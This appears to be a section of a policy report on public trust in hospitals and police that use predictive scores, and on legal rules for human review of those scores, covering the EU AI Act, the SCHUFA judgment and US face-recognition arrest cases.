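In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell compared with earlier years, and survival after transplant did not get worse. Other changes in care may have contributed, and younger patients could still have waited longer even though results improved on average. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital.

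An official review has since recommended larger changes. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to a September 2025 draft, the reviewers want a score based on need, which would use more than the current blood-test measure of liver disease and could include quality of life. They also recommend that the score not use age without adjustment, that patients be able to appeal their priority, and that people have a tool for calculating scores.

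A score based on need requires only the easier of two survival predictions. The British Liver Trust says that doctors can predict who is most likely to die without a transplant but find it difficult to predict how long someone will live after one. But under such a score, some livers will go to people too ill to gain many years from them.

In *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), Derek Manas, the medical director for transplantation, announced that the review was complete and would be implemented. PSC Support wants doctors at the transplant centres to keep their discretion over the other half of the livers until the new scheme proves fair, because some have used that discretion to help patients whom the score disadvantages. It points out that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

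## Trust in the institutions that use predictions

PSC Support's caution about the new liver scheme is partly a judgement about whom to trust. Most patients and crime victims can't check a transplant formula or a police risk score, so they have to decide whether to depend on the hospital or police force that uses it.

### What it means to trust a hospital or police force

In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people trust someone who seems to have ability, integrity and benevolence. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo apply this account to digital systems and the people who run them in *Trustworthy humans and machines*. A hospital shows ability if it tests its sepsis score on its own patients, integrity if it acts on a poor result, and benevolence if it uses the score to help patients and not just to save money. A police force shows ability if investigators corroborate face matches, integrity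 if it carries out the audits that national rules require, and benevolence if it cares what happens to the people it judges, including suspects.

An institution can have one of these qualities and lack another, so a patient could think a hospital's app excellent and still question the hospital's integrity. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google DeepMind identifiable data on 1.6 million patients for an app that would warn staff of acute kidney injury. *Artificial intelligence for good health*, a review of the ethics literature, reports questions about whether the app needed so much data, whether patients had properly consented and why DeepMind should keep the data indefinitely.

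Benevolence is harder to establish in policing than in health care because patients and hospitals usually want the same outcome, while suspects and police often don't. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo cite research in which benevolence was particularly important for trust in police surveillance technology. Police can't act solely in a suspect's interest, but they can check the suspect's alibi before making an arrest.

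The sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), explained how people come to trust systems they don't understand. They meet these systems at "access points", through staff who represent them. A nurse who calmly explains a sepsis alert may therefore increase a patient's trust in software that the nurse neither chose nor tested. A rude officer may make a woman doubt a sound risk score. Both encounters are much better evidence about the staff than about the software.

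Trust can therefore be high where it shouldn't be. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, rather than to increase trust. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each, and only one has software that deserves trust. If half the patients at each hospital trust its software, 100 of the 200 are right: 50 who trust the good software and 50 who distrust the bad. A publicity campaign that raised trust to 70% at both hospitals would leave the total at 100 (70 + 30). But if published test results moved trust to 80% at the hospital with good software and 20% at the other, 160 patients would be right, although average trust would still be 50%.

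Another philosopher, Katherine Hawley, distinguished distrust from merely not relying on someone. In her account, I trust you to do something if I believe you have a commitment to do it and rely on you to meet it. I distrust you if I believe you have the commitment but don't rely on you to meet it. A man whose colleague often gives him her leftover lunch may come to rely on getting it. If she eats it all one day, he has no reason to feel betrayed, because she never made a commitment to feed him.

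Hawley applied her account only to individuals and thought that, for institutions, only reliability mattered. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) extend her account to hospitals, with two changes. First, they accept an objection from Demir-Doğuoğlu and McLeod that people often have to rely on institutions they distrust. A patient in severe pain may distrust a clinic that uses the opioid risk software NarxCare but still need its prescriptions, and a woman may distrust the police but still rely on them to arrest the man threatening her because nobody else can. Second, they argue that distrust is justified when an institution lacks a commitment it ought to have, such as one to treat all patients fairly.

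Hawley's simpler view has some force, since a sepsis score that misses most cases harms patients whatever the hospital intended. But the hospital's commitment affects what it owes them. If managers knew about the missed cases and did nothing, improving the software would not fully resolve the patients' complaint. De Proost and Pozzi think an institution has to begin repairing trust by acknowledging what it did wrong.

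### How trust passes from an institution to its software

Patients seldom investigate each new doctor. Klincewicz writes in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that they trust the medical profession, and that this trust carries over to the individual doctor. He argues that this trust is justified only under certain conditions, including that the doctor's advice comes from reliable research or practice that the doctor is in a position to trust. A doctor who passes on a predictive system's score that she can't assess may not meet that condition, and her patient has no way of noticing.

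Doctors and nurses do something similar when they accept a tool because a regulator or employer has approved it. This is reasonable if the approval separates good tools from poor ones. Suppose 70% of the tools on the market are good, and a regulator approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones. Of every 100 tools, it approves 63 good ones and 9 poor ones, so an approved tool has an 88% chance of being good.

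If a hospital then buys whatever the regulator has approved, its choice adds no information. A nurse who assumes that the hospital ran its own equally strict test will put the chance at 95%, which is too high even though the regulator did its job.

The ideal experiment would tell some clinicians that a regulator had approved a tool and others that no one had. The closest results come from experiments that varied other signs of authority. Weggemans describes one by Pak and colleagues (2012), in which a picture of a physician on the screen of a diabetes decision aid increased trust in its advice among younger participants but not older ones. A picture is no evidence that the advice is sound, so the younger participants' extra trust had little basis. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment switched to the AI's answer more often when they read that the AI had been extensively tested,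 which is a more relevant reason to trust it.

Official backing doesn't always persuade professionals to follow predictions. Weggemans gives the example of a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consult a risk score before deciding on pretrial release. Most judges had ignored the score when it was optional. If they had followed it under the new law, 90% of defendants would have been released without having to post money bail. Judges granted such release in less than a third of cases, and within a few years the release rate was lower than before the law.

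One explanation is that the law made judges look at the tool's score, but they trusted themselves more. In a survey that Weggemans cites, judges generally believed their own judgement was more accurate. Alex Albright also found in 2019 that judges were more likely to override the tool's default recommendation, and impose harsher terms, for black defendants than for similar white ones.

Software failures can also reduce trust in the institution that uses the software. Klincewicz argues that trust in an institution protects its individual members from blame when something goes wrong, but does not protect the institution itself. If a sepsis alert fails, a patient may forgive the nurse but stop trusting the hospital. Patients may also feel betrayed by a doctor who accepted software without questioning it. Trust in the police may fall even without a failure. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional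 factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, cite an experiment in which people who had trusted the police reported less trust after reading about number-plate cameras.

### What patients and the public say

Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults in June and July 2023 for *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers people who were in hospital care when surveyed. The broadest recent survey, from 2025, appears in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). It covers government agencies in general in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries.

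| Survey | Respondents | Statement or outcome | Share who agreed or were confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and Platt | 2,039 US adults | My health system will use AI responsibly | 34% |
| Nong and Platt | 2,039 US adults | It will make sure an AI tool doesn't harm me | 42% |
| Multinational survey | About 13,500 hospital patients | AI will give accurate information about my diagnosis | 44% |
| OECD | Adults in member countries | Government AI will treat people fairly | 35% |
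| OECD | Adults in member countries | Humans will keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| OECD | Adults in member countries | Government AI will improve services | 43% |

People who weren't counted as trusting weren't necessarily hostile. Nong and Platt offered four answers, from "not true" to "very true", and classed the lower two as low trust, so some people in that group may have trusted their health system a little. The OECD describes the 35% of people who were confident of none of six good outcomes as "very sceptical", but this group would include anyone who answered "don't know" to all six. On average, about a quarter of answers to each question were neutral or "don't know".

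General trust in the health system was the strongest predictor in Nong and Platt's analysis. People who trusted the system had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. If 20% of low-trust patients trusted it to do so, about 52% of otherwise similar high-trust patients would too. But the survey measured trust only once, so it can't show that raising trust in a hospital would raise trust in its software. Some people may simply be more trusting of both.

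Trust was also lower among patients who had experienced discrimination while seeking care. Compared with patients who had not, they had 0.66 times the odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly and 0.57 times the odds of believing it would protect them from harm. If 36% of patients without this experience trusted the system with AI, the first ratio would imply that about 27% of patients with it did. Patients who have experienced discrimination have direct evidence about the institution, though they may have none about its software.

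Among respondents with the same general trust and the same answer about discrimination, Black respondents were no less likely than white respondents to trust the health system to use AI, and were slightly more likely to expect protection from harm. Black patients' average trust could still be lower if they experience more discrimination. This suggests that hospitals should look at how they have treated patients before they attribute distrust to race or culture.

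In the OECD survey, 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination were very sceptical. Scepticism was also higher among women (38%, against 31% of men), people over 50 (41%, against 24% of those under 30) and people with less education (42%, against 28% of the highly educated). Distrust in government probably doesn't fully explain the age gap, because older people trusted their national governments slightly more than younger people did.

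Survey results are mixed on whether people who know more about AI trust it more. In the OECD survey, about three in ten people who said they could explain AI to others were very positive about government use of it, compared with one in ten of those unfamiliar with AI. In the hospital survey, 77% of self-described experts were confident that AI would improve health care, against 49% of all patients. But Nong and Platt found no clear association when they measured knowledge with a factual question about what AI could do. People who call themselves experts may already be enthusiastic about AI. Nong and Platt also showed every respondent a 90-second video about AI in health care, which may have narrowed the differences in knowledge.

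The Home Office's research found two-thirds support for police facial recognition. That figure can't be compared directly with those in the table, because someone may support using the technology to search for a murderer and still doubt that the police will handle her own photograph properly.

### Does it matter which police force uses the software?

Schiff and colleagues tested this with 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each person read that a law enforcement agency was considering an AI tool. They randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, and whether the tool predicted where crime would occur or looked for misconduct by officers. Half of the descriptions included a statement that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, and all of them included critics' concerns about errors and privacy.

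Participants trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the tool and share personal data with it when the sheriff used it. About 42% of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed doing so, compared with 35% of those who read about the sheriff. Overall support barely differed, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly below neutral.

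Schiff and colleagues attribute the difference in trust between the sheriff and the FBI to the sheriff's closeness to the community, but politics may explain much of it. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, and Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. An experiment comparing a local and a national agency with similar political reputations would separate the two explanations.

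The agency's admission that it lacked expertise made no detectable difference. This is worrying if trust should depend on ability, because the admission gave participants a good reason to think the agency wasn't ready. Some may have overlooked it, since it was only one sentence in a short description. Others may have thought the agency less able but given it credit for honesty. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but it shows that public support is poor evidence that a police force can use its software competently.

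It made little difference on average whether the software targeted the public or the police. There was some evidence that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing, and Democrats were somewhat more favourable than Republicans to using AI to detect police misconduct.

### Does transparency raise trust?

*Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey of 313 patients in an American health system that serves many people with little money or insurance. Of these patients, 92% emphasised transparency and 82% wanted clinicians to oversee the software. These answers don't show whether patients would trust an institution more after it explained itself.

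Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, tested the effect of explanations in two Belgian experiments. Participants read about government plans to use AI to find damaged roads, detect tax fraud and track crowds. Some then read about safeguards, which differed by group: independent lawyers would supervise the projects, the software's decisions would be fully explainable, civil servants would review every decision, or staff would check for discrimination.

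The extra information had little effect on trust, support or willingness to share data. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better. Discrimination and worries about privacy were both associated with lower trust. One participant recalled losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date between her and her mother, and a promise of explainable software probably did little to outweigh that experience.

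The safeguards were promises by the government about its own conduct. A careless government could make the same promises as a careful one, so a sceptical citizen had little reason to change her mind. The result doesn't rule out an effect from published error rates or an independent audit. Participants also judged three very different projects together, and reassurance about tax fraud software may have little effect on someone who was thinking about potholes.

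Horvath, James and colleagues found a more encouraging result in Britain, reported in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. Participants judged systems for processing visas and parking permits whose features the researchers varied at random. They were more accepting of systems that were more accurate, more transparent and open to appeal, and that involved no private company. This design may exaggerate the features' influence because it makes them easy to compare, whereas a real applicant usually sees one system and may never read how it works. But a right of appeal and a higher accuracy rate are more substantial than a general assurance of good conduct.

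Degli-Esposti and Arroyo identify another limit of transparency. It helps people control an institution only if they can act on what they learn. A patient who dislikes a clinic's software may be able to go elsewhere, but a suspect can't choose a different police force. An outside body with the power to stop a bad system is more useful to a suspect than a clear explanation of it. Transparency can still serve O'Neill's aim of matching trust to trustworthiness without raising trust, since publishing a poor test result ought to lower it.

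### Whose account professionals believe

Trust most directly affects the person being judged when she disagrees with the score. De Proost and Pozzi argue that clinicians often treat NarxCare's scores as more credible than what patients tell them. Doctors can't confirm pain the way an X-ray confirms a broken leg, so a patient's treatment depends on whether her doctor believes her. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when the doctor gives her word too little weight because of prejudice. A score may reinforce that prejudice by making it look objective.

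A doctor can doubt a patient's risk score without completely trusting the patient. Epic's opioid score wrongly flagged about 13 patients for each one it flagged correctly. If every flagged patient said she was not at risk, whether or not it was true, the doctor would learn nothing from her denial, but there would still be about a 93% chance (13 in 14) that she was right.

The evidence that clinicians wrongly believe scores over patients comes mainly from arguments and individual cases, such as the woman whose NarxCare record included drugs for her dogs. The cases show that this can happen but not how often. Experiments on automation bias provide indirect support, because clinicians did follow wrong advice from software, but the advice mostly conflicted with a scan or written case notes rather than a patient's own account. A better test would give doctors the same patient with a high score,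 a low score or no score, and measure how much they believed the patient's account.

### Learning about a score and contesting it

Patients can't dispute a score if they don't know it exists. Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI during their care* (2024) reports on a survey of 313 patients, most of whom wanted to know when AI was involved. Although 84% were familiar with commercial AI, fewer than half realised that doctors use AI to support medical decisions.

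These surveys are good evidence of what patients want, but not of what they would do with the information. The best evidence of behaviour comes from Medicare Advantage health insurance, where patients appealed only about 12% of denials and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Suppose an institution makes 1,000 wrong decisions because of a score, half of the people affected learn about the score, 12% of those people appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The institution would correct 48 errors, or 96 if it told everyone about the score. If it still told only half but made appealing easy enough that half of those people appealed, it would correct 200.

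De Proost and Pozzi write that patients with high NarxCare scores have no effective way to clear their records or find out which factors produced the score, and that bureaucracy and jargon make it harder to ask. In *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, Jackson (2026) recommends setting guidelines on informed consent and deciding clearly, before a tool goes into use, who is accountable for it.

More trust could lead to more appeals or fewer. A patient who trusts her insurer may assume that its refusal was correct, while one who distrusts it may think an appeal is pointless. The low appeal rate fits both explanations, as well as simpler ones such as illness and lack of time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure patients' trust before a refusal and record who appealed afterwards.

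### Avoiding care and not reporting crimes

Distrust could also lead people to avoid these institutions altogether. Schiff and colleagues cite earlier research linking trust in the police to cooperation with them, and their own participants were less willing to share data with the agency they trusted less. But refusing a hypothetical request is much easier than not reporting an assault. Nong and Platt also measured attitudes, not whether patients missed appointments.

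Luz withheld information from the Spanish police out of fear and shame, so her case isn't evidence that people avoid the police because of software. Of the three ways trust might affect the person judged, avoidance has the weakest evidence. Researchers could improve that evidence by comparing clinic visits or crime reports in places that introduced a system at different times, and checking whether the numbers fell most among people who already distrusted the institution. A fall in reported crime could mean less crime or less reporting, but a survey asking residents about crimes they had suffered would help to distinguish the two.

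If distrust does keep people away from medical care, it can also distort the predictions. Suppose two groups of equal size each contain 100 seriously ill people, but 80 seek care in the first and 50 in the second. Software that learns from medical records will find illness only five-eighths as common in the second group. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the cost-based software underestimated Black patients' needs because they had received less care. De Proost and Pozzi note that the researchers suggested distrust of the health system as one possible explanation for this difference in care. They also quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's reply that the underlying problem is the medical industry's "lack of trustworthiness". If she is right, a campaign to persuade Black patients to trust hospitals would be the wrong remedy unless the hospitals first corrected the software and the treatment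 that gave patients reason to stay away.

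## Rules that keep a human in the decision

A hospital or police force can try to earn trust by promising that a person, rather than software, will make the final decision. European, American and British law increasingly requires this. But in the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists often failed to correct the software's errors. Requiring a person to decide may therefore achieve little unless the rules also affect what that person knows, checks and has time to do.

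### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include much medical software and many tools that police, border agencies and welfare offices use.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses.

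Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the requirement is hard to enforce. A developer might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The paper also argues that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is part of that context, and the company that sells a sepsis score can't control how many patients each nurse has.

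The European Commission's *Article 26* gives hospitals and police forces duties of their own. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Support could turn out to be the most useful of the four requirements for oversight if courts decide that it includes enough time, which the article doesn't mention.

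Article 26 also requires institutions to tell people when a high-risk system has contributed to a decision about them, and Article 86 lets people who believe a decision has harmed them ask what part the system played. Both rights apply to a list of uses that includes welfare benefits, health insurance and emergency triage. Diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on the list, so a patient whose doctor followed a sepsis score may have neither right. A separate directive governs what people must be told when police use these systems.

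The Act has more specific rules for face recognition. Police may not make a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on the output" of a face search made after the event. For face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies are the most likely to use the technology, but EU or national law can exempt them from the second check where it would be disproportionate.

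A second check is worth much less if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose the software returns 100 false matches and the first checker catches 50. If the second checker catches half of the rest, 25 get through. But the 50 that the first checker missed are probably the closest lookalikes, and if the second checker catches only five of them, 45 get through.

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also generally doesn't cover maps of likely burglary areas, because it concerns predictions about people.

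Simple checklists may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which describes VioGén well. But the Spanish interior ministry says that VioGén doesn't use machine learning, so it could argue that the Act doesn't apply.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also softens a duty that was already in force, so that organisations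 must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

One of its changes could improve testing, because institutions that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, if this is strictly necessary.

### When a score is already a decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for institutions to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

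A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case.

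Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants would have no effective protection, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so.

Under the judgment, a score's actual influence matters more than its official status as advice. The Wisconsin bail trial showed that a high rate of agreement with a score doesn't reveal how much the score influenced decisions. An institution could measure this influence by withholding the score in a random sample of cases.

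The case concerned credit, and courts have yet to decide what else its reasoning covers. It would most easily extend to an insurer or clinic that buys scores from an outside company. Police work falls under a separate directive with similar wording.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a different test, under which a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". It also lets organisations make more kinds of significant decision by software alone, provided they tell the person, let her respond and give her a human review if she wants one. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

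The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can add detail through regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office has long advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to change a result, and that their involvement must be more than token. A qualified doctor with that authority and competence could still approve a batch of refusals at one a second, so a regulator would also have to look at how long she spends on each case and how often she changes the result.

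### Face matches and arrest warrants

American courts have begun to decide how much checking the constitution requires before an arrest. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes one such case in detail. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran the man's image through face recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Kilmer then swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched.

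Police arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank. He sued Kilmer.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the wrongful-arrest suit continue. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared relying on the software without question to relying on a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

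At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still gain immunity from the suit if the evidence supports his account. The ruling also came from a single trial-level judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

A human check had already failed in this case. Another court had approved the arrest warrant, but Kilmer's complaint didn't mention face recognition, so that court had no reason to ask about it. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if it had known how Kilmer identified Osorio. The Florence police had a written policy that a face recognition match was only a lead and could not establish probable cause, the level of suspicion needed for an arrest, without further investigation. Nobody seems to have checked whether Kilmer followed that policy. A policy text from the Kentucky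 League of Cities contains a similar rule.

Courts also have to decide what counts as corroboration. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, after face recognition produced her name and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. A federal judge dismissed her suit in August 2025, finding that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

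The line-up made Woodruff's case much harder to win than Osorio's, though a line-up that follows a face search may add little evidence.

Detroit now has rules that address this problem, which it adopted in 2024 to settle a suit by Robert Williams. The city also paid him $300,000. According to Eurasia Review, detectives can't hold a line-up based only on a face match, and they can't seek a warrant based only on a match followed by a line-up. They must document independent evidence and have a supervisor review it. The settlement also required an audit of earlier cases in which police had used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

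The article's test for whether a case meets this standard is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and see what still connects the suspect to the crime. Nothing would remain in Osorio's case, by his account. In Woodruff's case, the line-up would also have to be removed, because police put her in it only after the software suggested her.

Requiring independent evidence before police arrest a suspect found by a face search can also prevent the arrest of guilty people. Suppose 100 face searches each produce a suspect, and 60 of those suspects are guilty. Detectives find independent evidence against 45 of the guilty suspects and, through bad luck or error, against two of the 40 innocent ones. The rule would prevent 38 wrongful arrests, but 15 guilty people would stay free unless police found more evidence later.

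Most American police forces are not bound to such rules by a court settlement. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city of Fargo, which is defending a similar suit, acknowledges that its police had no formal written policy on face recognition and no in-house training. The city denies that its detective relied on the match alone and stresses that other agencies ran the searches. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that two Cleveland police employees involved in a face search testified that they had never been trained in the technology.

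New laws could fill the gap or widen it. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. But The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework would override state AI laws without setting any minimum standard for police.

### American rules on clinical software

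American health law relies on human judgement less obviously. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration began applying this exemption less strictly. For example, it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate. Software that analyses medical images still doesn't qualify for the exemption.

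When software is exempt from testing by the regulator, the clinician's ability to check its output takes the place of that testing. This is adequate only if she has the time and incentive to check, so hospitals that buy exempt software have more need to test it themselves.

Since May 2025, the 2024 civil rights rule on decision tools has required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A federal court struck down the rule's protections for gender identity in October 2025 but left the duty in place for race, age and disability.

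The rule's focus on inputs can let bias go unnoticed. The cost-prediction software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital that only looked for race among the inputs would have missed the software's bias. The rule's general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but someone has to discover the bias first.

### Can people do what the rules require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, examined 41 policies that called for a human role. He concluded that people can't reliably do what most of these policies require, such as recognising wrong recommendations. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. They also shift blame from the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it to the front-line employee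 who approved a bad decision.

Green proposes that institutions justify a tool before they use it. An agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse permission.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, makes a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the software's output.

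Defenders of human review can point to errors that people caught. In the child protection trial, workers who had the score appear to have done better than the score alone would have. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a casino's false match that led police in Reno, Nevada, to arrest Jason Killinger. A second detective watched video of the man the casino had actually banned and saw that he was someone else. But she did this only after the arrest and, according to court records, was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that it was wrongful. The police force had someone who could recognise the mistake, but it had no procedure for having her check the match before the arrest and recording what she found.

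Review also gives people a chance to be heard, which matters even if reviewers are no more accurate than the software. Osorio's best evidence was that he had been at work in another state. A face search can't use that kind of evidence, so a person had to listen to him.

Adding a reviewer can reduce a tool's errors and still leave more than staff would make without the tool. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 20 of them but overturns 10 correct results. The total falls to 90. If staff without any software would have made 85 errors, the institution should not have bought the tool. A rule that requires only a reviewer would not reveal this, but Green's proposal would, because the agency would have to make the comparison first.

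Green's argument about blame is harder to assess. Osorio sued the detective, as Green would expect, but on Osorio's account Kilmer concealed how he had made the identification and deserves much of the blame. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The threat of a lawsuit may give them less reason to do so, since a court could hold them liable for an unchecked match. Employees deserve less blame when their employer has given them no time or means to check.

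Green's proposal also has practical problems. Good evidence about oversight often comes from using a tool on real cases, so an agency may not have that evidence before it adopts the tool. A limited trial with a fixed end date would be a reasonable compromise. Public approval may be a weak test of competence, as the experiment by Schiff and colleagues suggested.

### What each duty would detect

A requirement for "human oversight" lets the institution decide what the person does. More specific duties can reveal particular kinds of error, though each misses others.

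| Duty | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on local cases | Poor calibration or an unsuitable threshold | How staff respond to the score |
| Find independent evidence before acting | A wrong match or score in one case | People whom the software failed to flag |
| Log each score, decision and override | Rushed reviews, and overrides that favour one group | Whether the final decisions were right |
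| Audit a random sample | Errors that nobody complained about | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
| Tell people and let them appeal | Facts missing from the file | Errors affecting people who don't appeal |

Of these duties, only independent corroboration is likely to prevent a wrongful arrest, but it depends on somebody enforcing it. It is also harder to apply to forecasts, because nobody can check whether a defendant will offend next year in the way that a detective can check where a suspect was last August. The nearest equivalent for a forecast is to look for relevant facts not included in the score, as the better bail judges did.

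Logs are most useful if they show what the employee thought before seeing the score. They also have to last long enough. Kilmer seems to have run his search within weeks of the incident in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case the following May. If he had worked under the AI Act and his force had kept the software's logs for only the required six months, it could have deleted them before Osorio was cleared. (Article 26 separately requires police to record each such search in the case file.)

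The right size for an audit depends on how common the errors are. British police must audit 1% of their retrospective face-search records, which would be about 3,000 a year nationally. If officers mishandled 2% of searches, the national sample would include about 60 mishandled searches. But a force that made 1,000 searches would audit ten, and would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. Small forces could pool their samples, or audit every search that led to an arrest.
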